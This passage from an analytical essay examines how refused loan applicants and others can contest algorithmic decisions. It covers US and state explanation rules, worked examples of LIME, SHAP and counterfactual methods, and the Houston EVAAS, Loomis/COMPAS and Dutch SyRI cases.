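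The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, in a notice that covered 67 guidance documents. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the grounds were that nobody is entitled to rely on unlawful guidance and that the bureau should reissue lawful guidance only where it reduces the burden of compliance. These general grounds do not show whether the bureau had read ECOA correctly.

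Circulars explain a legal duty and cannot create or abolish one. ECOA still requires a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the action taken, with no exception for complicated models. Refused applicants can also sue the lender themselves. Without the circular, a lender may find it easier to argue in court that an explanation method that is usually right is good enough. That argument looks weak, because the Act requires the reasons for the decision about the particular applicant, and an average success rate does not supply them.

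The bureau then amended Regulation B itself, finalising changes on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The three principal changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons, remove the provisions on disparate impact, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders.

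The first change leaves the wording of the duty to give reasons intact, but it makes the statement less useful for fighting discrimination, which was the first purpose the Senate committee gave for the duty. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the National Consumer Law Center, reports that the bureau now says ECOA does not cover disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. An applicant whose letter mentioned her postcode might once have asked whether refusals by postcode hit one ethnic group hardest. On the bureau's new reading, that pattern alone would not establish a violation of ECOA. She would need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of their ethnicity, which a list of factors seldom provides.

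### New rules in Colorado and California

Two states have written explanation duties that extend well beyond credit, and both apply from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new law's start.

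The Colorado law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, which means that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Like the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, the law can therefore cover decisions in which a loan officer makes the final choice. But it exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. A language model that left an applicant's second income out of its summary of her application might be exempt, although the omission could lead the loan officer to refuse her.

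Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The person can ask the deployer to correct wrong data, but not a score or prediction. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, know the principal factors behind the system's output and have authority to overturn the decision.

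The Act does not explicitly require that the person herself receive the reasons. The draft rules of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), add that requirement. Under the draft, a deployer must give the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and it fails to comply if it cannot. The position that the federal bureau withdrew for credit would become a state rule for jobs and housing as well. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concludes that employers could not use a hiring tool whose vendor cannot produce the principal reasons for an individual output.

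This is less demanding than it sounds, because the draft treats "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. More usefully, the draft also requires the deployer to identify any inference that was a principal reason for the decision, and the personal data behind it. In the earlier example, an agent mistook an insolvent firm for the applicant's employer. A letter that listed only "income" as the reason would give her little to respond to. If the lender wrote that it had inferred unreliable income from her employer's identity, she could reply that her employer is solvent. The lender could write this only if it had traced the agent's steps well enough to identify the inference.

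The wording may change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the revised draft still went beyond the statute. A duty to give reasons is open to that objection, since the Act requires only a description of the decision and the system's role. The department's best answer is that lawmakers told it to ensure "meaningful and understandable information", which is hard to provide without reasons. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the rules being published and taking effect, whereas the department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

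Colorado's law has broad exceptions. A deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. The law does not cover decisions made to prevent fraud or money laundering, or most decisions by health-care bodies subject to federal privacy rules, except those about employment. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. A lender that sends the federal notice does not need to send a second one if the first also meets the state's requirements. Under the August draft, the lender would have to add the details about the system and the rights to correction and review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

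The regulations from California's privacy agency, approved on 23 September 2025 (Skadden, *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations*, 2025), apply to far fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer understands the output, considers the other information and has authority to change the result. Small companies are also exempt, unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits.

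Where California's rules apply, the business must give notice before using the system. Afterwards the consumer can ask what the system was for, how it processed her information, what it produced and how the business used that output. According to the National Law Review, an earlier draft would have required the advance notice to explain the system's logic, but the final version requires that explanation only on request. A consumer who never asks may therefore never receive an explanation, whereas Colorado's disclosure comes automatically after an adverse outcome. California also requires the business to offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a human who can overturn it, with an exception for some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

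California's rules give loan applicants less than they appear to, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs customer data at financial institutions. That includes most of what a bank collects from someone applying for a personal loan, so a refused borrower in California will still depend mainly on ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers data sets that California exempts.

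### How much a short list can explain

The commentary to Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A short list is practical because she can read it in a minute, and it may reveal an error that a counterfactual explanation would miss, such as a stranger's debt in her file. If the letter gives "unpaid debts" as a reason, an applicant who has none will know something is wrong. If the debt came from a credit report, she can get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry.

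But a list of factors does not show how they combine. Suppose the scorecard lender names income and credit use. If the applicant raises only her income points to the level of those who just passed, she scores 58. If she does the same only for credit use, she scores 54. She needs both changes to pass, with a score of 62. Another lender's model might refuse people only when low income and heavy credit use occur together, so either change would be enough. Both lenders could truthfully give her the same two reasons, and she would not know whether she had to fix one problem or both.

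A lender using a scorecard could easily remove this doubt by printing her points beside the pass mark, and the law probably should require that. The second lender could add a sentence saying that either change would have been enough. If a model combines hundreds of interacting factors, the lender would first have to find out which combinations mattered in her case, and it may not be able to do that reliably.

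Giving a short list of reasons also assumes that a few factors matter much more than the rest. If a hundred factors each lower an applicant's score by a tenth of a point and she misses the pass mark by ten points, any four of them account for only 4 per cent of the shortfall.

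## Standard explanation methods applied to a refused loan

A lender with a scorecard can see from an applicant's points where she fell short. A model with hundreds of interacting factors doesn't produce such a list, so the lender has to find the reasons by running the model on altered copies of her file and recording how the output changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are standard ways of doing this. A lender can use any of them to pick the reason codes in a refusal letter, but the choice of method and its settings can change the reason the applicant reads.

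A very small model can show why. It refuses a loan only if the applicant has a short credit history and high credit use.

| | High credit use | Low credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | refuse | accept |
| Long history | accept | accept |

The applicant has a short credit history and high credit use, so the model refuses her loan. The model's output f is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance.

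### How the methods work

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. It then fits a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum of the factors, by making this total as small as possible:

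Σ<sub>z</sub> π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The small model has only four possible files. Suppose LIME gives the applicant's own file a weight of 16, each file that differs in one trait a weight of 4, and the file that differs in both a weight of 1. The best-fitting formula is then

g = 0.8 × (short history) + 0.8 × (high use) − 0.64

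where each trait counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. For her file this gives 0.96, close to the true output of 1. If LIME weights all four files equally, both coefficients drop to 0.5 and the formula gives 0.75. The size of a coefficient therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user has chosen. A sum also cannot express the model's actual rule. In LIME's formula high use always counts against the applicant, whereas the model ignores it when the history is long. With a real credit file LIME has to sample copies at random, and a second run may produce different coefficients.

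SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, applies a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. The factors take the place of the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for some reference customer. Factor i receives

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

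N is the set of n factors, and S is any group of factors that leaves out i. To find v(S), the software builds a file with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference customer's values for the rest, and runs the model on it. The last bracket is the change in output when factor i switches from the reference customer's value to the applicant's. The fraction weights these changes so that they sum to an average over every order in which the factors could switch. The n factors form 2<sup>n</sup> groups, more than a million for a file with 20 factors, so practical versions often estimate the average from a sample.

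Starting from a reference customer who has neither trait, the two factors can switch in only two orders. If history switches first, the output stays at 0, because a short history alone does not lead to a refusal. If history switches second, high use is already in place and the output rises from 0 to 1. The average change for history is 0.5, and by symmetry high use also gets 0.5.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches all the files that would receive the opposite decision for the one closest to the applicant's, according to some measure of distance. In the example, the applicant would have got the loan with either a longer credit history or lower credit use. Which of these files is closer depends on how many percentage points of credit use count as equal to a year of credit history, and somebody has to choose that number. Some programs avoid the choice by returning several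 counterfactuals.

### One refusal, several correct reasons

If the reference customer instead has a long history and high use, switching the history raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order. Switching the use does nothing because both customers already have high use. SHAP therefore assigns 1 to short history and 0 to high use.

| Explanation | Short history | High use |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, reference customer with neither trait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
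| SHAP, reference customer with high use only | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP, reference customer with short history only | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | changing it is enough | changing it is enough |

Every row is correct, but as with the scorecard, the main reason depends on the comparison, because each SHAP row accounts for the difference between the applicant and a particular customer. Lenders often average over many reference customers, but the result still depends on which customers they choose. If half of them have neither trait, 40 per cent have only high use and 10 per cent have only a short history, history gets 0.65 and use gets 0.35.

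If the letter names only her short credit history, the applicant may wait years for it to lengthen when she could have paid down her cards in a month. The counterfactuals are therefore the most useful to her for recourse, but they can also mislead. Huang and Grote note that counterfactuals often leave out how one factor affects another. Suppose she lowers her credit use by opening a new card, which raises her total limit. The new account also shortens the average age of her accounts, which worsens her history if the lender measures it by that average.

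The best explanation for contesting the decision may be a different one. Suppose her credit history is really twelve years long, but most of it is filed under a former surname. She will see the mistake at once if the lender gives short history as the reason. If the reason given is high credit use, she may pay off her cards, get the loan next time and never learn that the lender's file was wrong. Huang and Grote observe that the factors useful for recourse and for contesting a decision tend not to overlap, since nobody can act on a counterfactual about race, but someone alleging discrimination needs it.

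### Unstable and manipulated explanations

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP output is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with a different logic. The lender could concede that the explanation was wrong and still keep the decision. This objection is strong against LIME, whose formula g is a separate model. It is weaker against exact SHAP values, which come from running the lender's own model and always add up to the difference in its outputs. It hardly applies to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered file and see whether the decision changes.

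Leonelli also objects that very similar applicants can receive very different explanations even when the model makes the same prediction for them. An applicant who compares letters with a friend in nearly the same position might reasonably conclude that neither letter gives the real reason.

A lender could also exploit how these methods work to hide discrimination. When LIME alters factors separately, many of its copies describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A lender could train a second model to recognise such files, then have its system refuse real applicants by postcode but decide the impossible files by income. If 950 of LIME's 1,000 copies are impossible, the fitted formula will mostly reflect income, and an applicant refused because of her postcode will get a letter citing her income. SHAP is vulnerable to the same trick because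 it mixes two customers' values in one file. An auditor who compared the system's decisions on real applicants would have a better chance of detecting the discrimination.

A lender can hide something more easily with counterfactuals, because it can choose which true one to send. Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, discuss this practice as explanation hacking.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to turn such strengths and weaknesses into scores. They started from 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept those that at least ten of the surveys cited. ChatGPT drafted ratings from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and the three researchers then revised every one of them against the literature. A legal expert among them determined which properties each provision of the AI Act requires.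 For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, the ratings and weights give these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for the instructions that providers must give deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). The ranking did not change when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which involve most of the judgement. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

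SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is hard to accept. It rests partly on a top rating for leaving out only factors that are irrelevant to the output. In the example, SHAP gives high use a value of 0 when the reference customer also has high use, even though lower use would have got the applicant her loan. SHAP received 4 and LIME 1 for resistance to manipulation, but this rating concerns altered inputs, so it gives little assurance against a lender that has altered the model.

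Measuring faithfulness directly isn't straightforward either, because there are several criteria for it and they can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) is about this problem. In the small model, the explanation "short history" passes one natural test and fails another. It passes the first because the refusal disappears when the applicant's history is lengthened. The second test is to give a short history to a customer who has neither trait, and the explanation fails because the model still doesn't refuse that customer.

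### What it takes to show that a refusal was wrong

To get a refusal reversed, an applicant has to show more than that the explanation looks odd. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out what else she must show by distinguishing two ways a decision can be correct. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to lend if Y = 1 and refuse if Y = 0. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own principle of lending to people who will repay, whether or not anyone else approves of it.

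The lender cannot observe Y in advance, so it sets a threshold τ for the risk it will accept. If X stands for the applicant's features, the epistemically correct decision is to lend when

P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ

that is, when the true probability of repayment among people with her features is above the threshold. The lender doesn't know that probability either. Its actual decision uses a model's estimate, calculated from whatever the file records about her.

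Suppose a lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, people with the applicant's features repay 94 per cent of the time, and the model estimates her chance at 85 per cent. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, but it is still normatively correct if she would have lost her job and defaulted. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an applicant who can show either kind of error has a claim that the lender should accept by its own standards.

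They think standard explanations cannot establish either kind. The usual hope is that an applicant will compare an explanation with common sense and notice a conflict. Their example uses a well-known German data set of 1,000 borrowers, 700 of them good risks. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, with no limit on its depth. It refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the requested amount a positive weight. A slightly larger loan should not make somebody a better risk, so the model has made a mistake somewhere. But the mistake may be that it would accept the request for 1,382, not that it refused the one for 1,344.

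Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with a model of one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment is x itself, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. The lender's model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. A counterfactual applicant at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. Two people this similar should get the same decision, so the model has made an error within a short distance of the applicant. The error is the approval at 0.26, where the true probability of repayment is only 0.26, and the refusal at 0.2 was correct.

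LIME can reveal even less. Around x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, while the true probability increases. LIME reports the falling estimate perfectly, which conflicts with the correct intuition that the probability rises. Yet the model makes the right decision for everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, because only its probabilities are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues get the same result for Anchors, a method that finds short if-then rules. They do not give a separate theorem for SHAP, but they note that even a variant built around counterfactuals relies heavily on files far from the applicant's, so it cannot reliably reveal even an error close to the applicant's file.

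The proofs are convincing, but the error rates in the German example give a refused borrower stronger evidence than the explanations do. The deep tree was right about 68 per cent of the 200 borrowers held back for testing, whereas a lender that approved everybody would have been right about 70 per cent. The tree also refused 26.4 per cent of the good risks. These rates imply that it refused 70 people, 37 of whom were good risks. Anyone it refused could point out, without LIME or a counterfactual, that its refusals were wrong more often than right, which would be a reason to withdraw the model. The paper describes the tree as overfitted, so the example shows that strange explanations can occur, but not how often they do.

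### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that the data was wrong. If the applicant proves that her credit history is twelve years long, and the model accepts her once the file is corrected, the lender could defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is wrong about people with her true record. To show this, she needs to see the values in her file and test a limited number of corrections on the model. A list of important factors gives her neither. The correction must also change the decision. In the small model, correcting either trait would do so, but correcting an error in her recorded income would not.

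Another kind is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally good models that decide the same person's case differently. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models with nearly the same accuracy that disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 accept her. If she should be refused, 40 models are wrong, and if she should be accepted, 60 are. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general the chance of error is at least

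min(share of models that accept her, share that refuse her)

provided that the data about her are correct.

The 40 per cent bound applies only before anyone knows which model the lender will draw, so it does not mean that her refusal has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Her lender has drawn a model that refuses her. If refusal is the right decision, the models that are wrong about her are the 40 that would have accepted her, and the lender is not using any of them. An applicant who had been accepted could also cite the same split as evidence that she should have been refused. The split does show that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to examine the case but not enough to reverse the decision. Agreement among the models would not prove them right either, since they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

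The reason the models disagree also matters. If their estimates run from 89 to 91 per cent around a threshold of 90, the applicant is a borderline case and more models would not help. If they run from 60 to 98 per cent, the training data contain little about people like her, and the lender should find out more before deciding.

Neglected evidence is any fact outside the model's fixed list of features that would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. Similarly, a loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better job. To defend the use of such evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the lender knows the true probabilities, decisions that take extra features into account will on average contain no more normative errors than decisions that ignore them.

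The theorem needs a qualification when the threshold is not 50 per cent. Suppose a lender requires an 85 per cent chance of repayment, and each of 100 applicants has a 90 per cent chance. It accepts them all and is wrong about ten. New evidence then divides them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 with an 80 per cent chance. The lender now refuses the second group, 40 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 40 errors instead of ten. It may still make more money, because one default can cost more than several lost customers. The theorem also does not account for applicants' tendency to submit only favourable evidence. Neither problem justifies ignoring the job contract, but the lender will have to judge how much weight to give it without help from the model.

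Freiesleben and colleagues believe the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence. Their case is strongest for the data in the file, which the right of access covers. Their case for new facts is also plausible, because the right to express one's point of view would mean little if the lender could ignore them. Their case for predictive multiplicity is weak, because the Court of Justice required controllers to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the lender never applied the other 99 models to anyone.

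### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals but give them a larger role. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they count a decision as contestable once the person has enough evidence for a review. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an error somewhere near the applicant's case is not enough to overturn the decision. Such an error could sometimes be enough to trigger a review, and predictive multiplicity easily would be.

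Discrimination is the clearest case. If an employer's model rejects a man but would have interviewed him had he been white, with everything else the same, he can use that counterfactual alone to demand that the employer revoke its decision, whether or not the model estimated his chances of success accurately. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude such ethical grounds, so their theorems do not count against this use of counterfactuals.

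Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same record, so the problem appears only when both traits are changed together. With five protected traits, each with one alternative, there are 31 combinations to test, and the number roughly doubles with every further trait. Some cases also need facts that querying the model cannot supply. Kyle Behm, whose case Huang and Grote discuss, lost job opportunities after personality tests that led employers to reject people with certain mental health conditions. He needed to show that a better test result would have got him an interview and that his result was connected to his bipolar disorder. He also had reports from earlier jobs showing that the disorder had not affected his work.

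A counterfactual can also lead someone to neglected evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun, but would have predicted a lower risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is sensible in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual which assumption to dispute, and his diagnosis is the evidence against it, but he needs to know a good deal of medicine to make the connection.

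Huang and Grote therefore recommend letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and has seen earlier disputes. This would also make it harder for a lender to send only the counterfactuals that suit it. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. A refused borrower might use her first few questions to check doubtful facts in her file, and the rest to test whether traits the lender should not be using affect the decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much it is reasonable to spend on case workers. Still, a lender could offer a handful of questions for far less than the cost of a lawsuit, and the applicant would learn more from them than from any single explanation.

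### Justifications and the causes they can hide

Górski argues that lenders should give consumers the kind of reasons a judge gives. He bases this on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and how they defend it (the context of justification). LIME and SHAP belong to the context of discovery, and engineers use them to look for faults. In his view, a lender that passes their raw output to a borrower complies with the law in form only, which he calls a regulatory fiction.

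He cites studies, some of them his own, in which people were unsure what to make of such output. Lawyers, who are used to facts and chains of argument, did not find it easy to adjust to passages of text in which software had marked the words that most influenced its classification. Tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. If trained lawyers struggle, refused borrowers probably will too. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) also reports a focus study of what legal experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, undertaken because so little was known about it. Such studies can show whether an explanation makes sense to its readers. To find out whether it helps them contest a decision, researchers would have to plant errors in some files and count how many people found them with each type of explanation.

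Górski's argument works for the letter to the borrower but not for every legal use of an explanation. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived separate requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including the GDPR, fiduciary duties and product liability. Someone injured by a faulty product needs to know what in the product caused the harm, and a well-argued defence of its output would not meet that need.

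Even the justification in the letter can hide the real cause of a refusal, as the 40 per cent repayment rule hid the role of the applicant's postcode. Górski accepts as normal in law that the causes of a decision often differ from the reasons given for it. For a lender, this difference is more dangerous, because one hidden cause can affect thousands of decisions.

He suggests that a language model could write the justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep it accurate. This adds to the risk. He acknowledges that language models invent facts, and hopes the rules will help. But a system designed to write a convincing case for a decision can do so whether or not the reasons it gives influenced that decision. A regulator may also find it harder to spot a pattern in refusals if they come with well-written justifications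 than if they come with crude reason codes.

A lender could keep Górski's kind of letter and reduce this danger by testing each justification against the model before sending it. If the letter cites high credit use, the lender should lower that figure in a copy of the file, change nothing else and run the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, the letter should not present credit use as the deciding reason. In the two-trait example, high credit use and short history would each pass this test, so an honest lender would give both as alternatives. An agent's path varies from run to run, so the same test would take many runs.

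## Teacher ratings in Houston that nobody could check

The Houston Independent School District did not have the model that rated its teachers, so it could not test a score the way a lender with access to its model can test a refusal letter, by changing one fact and running the model again. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code and methods secret from both the district and the teachers. The district used low scores as grounds for ending contracts. In 2014 the local teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017), and in May 2017 a federal court ruled on whether their challenge could go ahead.

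### How one teacher's error reaches another's score

SAS's product, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), tries to measure how much a teacher adds to students' learning. It was the most widely used system of its kind in the United States when Amrein-Beardsley and Collins studied its effects in Houston in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System* (2012). The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the calculation in outline. The software compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, which indicates how much of the difference could be due to chance:

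index = (her students' average growth − average growth elsewhere) / standard error

An index of 2 or more is rated "well above", and an index under −2 is rated "well below". An index between −1 and 1 means "no detectable difference" from the average.

The real calculation has many more layers, but a simplified example with three teachers shows how their scores depend on each other. Suppose their classes are the same size, each teacher is compared with the average of all three, and the standard error is always 1.25. The district then discovers that it recorded teacher A's students as growing by 8 points when they grew by 5. The correction lowers the average from 5 to 4.

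| | Growth as first recorded | Index | Corrected growth | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 8 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Teacher B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Teacher C | 2 | −2.4 | 2 | −1.6 |

Teacher C's rating rises from "well below" to "below", although nothing in her own record has changed. She could have checked all her students' results without finding the error, because it was in Teacher A's data. She can't verify her score without everybody else's data, even though the calculation uses only subtraction and division.

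One class would move the average far less in a statewide comparison. But the ratings have sharp boundaries, and the teachers' expert pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 fall in different categories even though the difference between them isn't meaningful. The district told each teacher which students it had linked to her and what share of their instruction it attributed to her. Because teachers may share students, correcting a wrong share could also change a colleague's score.

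The district knew about this problem. It explained in its FAQ that it could not recalculate one teacher's score without paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility".

### The right to look for a mistake

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law. A teacher's job counts as property during the term of her contract, and beyond it if she has a continuing contract. Before dismissing her, her school district must tell her the reason in enough detail for her to show any error in it.

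The teachers relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 appeal, to explain what this requires when the reason is a technical result. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested. The appeals court overturned the dismissals because due process required that the controllers have a chance to test the samples themselves.

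The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas agreed that the same principle applied in Houston. The school district had given teachers a general description of EVAAS, a guide to reading their reports and the list of students. It conceded that nobody could recalculate a score from this material, and it had never checked SAS's results itself. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher would have, but he still couldn't reproduce the scores.

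The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to destroy SAS's business by exposing its trade secrets. The court agreed, but concluded that the proper remedy was to stop using the scores and keep the secrets confidential. The district also said the score was one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. The court found this hard to believe, because the district had made low value-added results an official reason for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

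The court called a score accurate only in the sense that SAS's software had calculated it as SAS intended, from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether such a score measures good teaching. The Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its purpose, and the court held that governments may use "blunt tools" with marginal results. It also rejected the teachers' claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and denied them equal protection.

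### A ruling that stopped short of a verdict

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the district asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The court refused it on the teachers' procedural due process claim and granted it on all the others. The court's reasoning strongly favoured the teachers on the due process claim, but it issued no final judgment that the district had violated the Constitution and no order banning the scores. *Operational Agency* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that the court found a violation of the teachers' due process rights. The result was still new, since earlier federal challenges to value-added scoring had failed, as Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020) note in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*.

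The parties settled in October 2017. According to Education Week, the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The scores were no easier to check than before. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended dismissals over value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

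### A secret risk score with warnings

A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to use COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting rearrest, although its maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how the tool weighed the answers. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), the defendant had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also accused him of being the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited the assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation and imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

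Loomis argued that he could not check the score without knowing how COMPAS had calculated it. The court replied that he could check the answers behind it, because his report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him. He could also see the resulting scores and argue that other facts contradicted them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the court never addressed the fact that he could not find out how much each answer counted. Even if every answer is correct, the calculation can still contain an error, which is what the Houston teachers wanted to be able to detect.

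Because Northpointe kept COMPAS's workings secret, the two sides disagreed about what the tool did. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of gender without deciding which side was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also rejected a written submission from Northpointe.

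The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must warn judges, among other things, that Northpointe keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

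These warnings can make a judge more cautious about every score, but they do not help the judge recognise a wrong one. Requiring independent reasons is a better safeguard, since a defendant can dispute those reasons on appeal. But nobody can test whether the score still influenced the sentence. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

### A simple decision tree in the Netherlands

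The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link files from different public bodies and identify people who might be committing benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. If SyRI flagged someone and analysts confirmed the result, the authorities could keep a risk report on that person for up to two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell them.

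The government described the model as a "simple decision tree". Each warning sign added points, rarer signs added more, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit. The legislative papers gave the example of a person with several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood who registered multiple vehicles in a short time. Anyone could add up such points, but the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that people could not change their behaviour to avoid detection. Someone wrongly listed in an official file as having three garages would not know that garages mattered, and might not know that a report existed.

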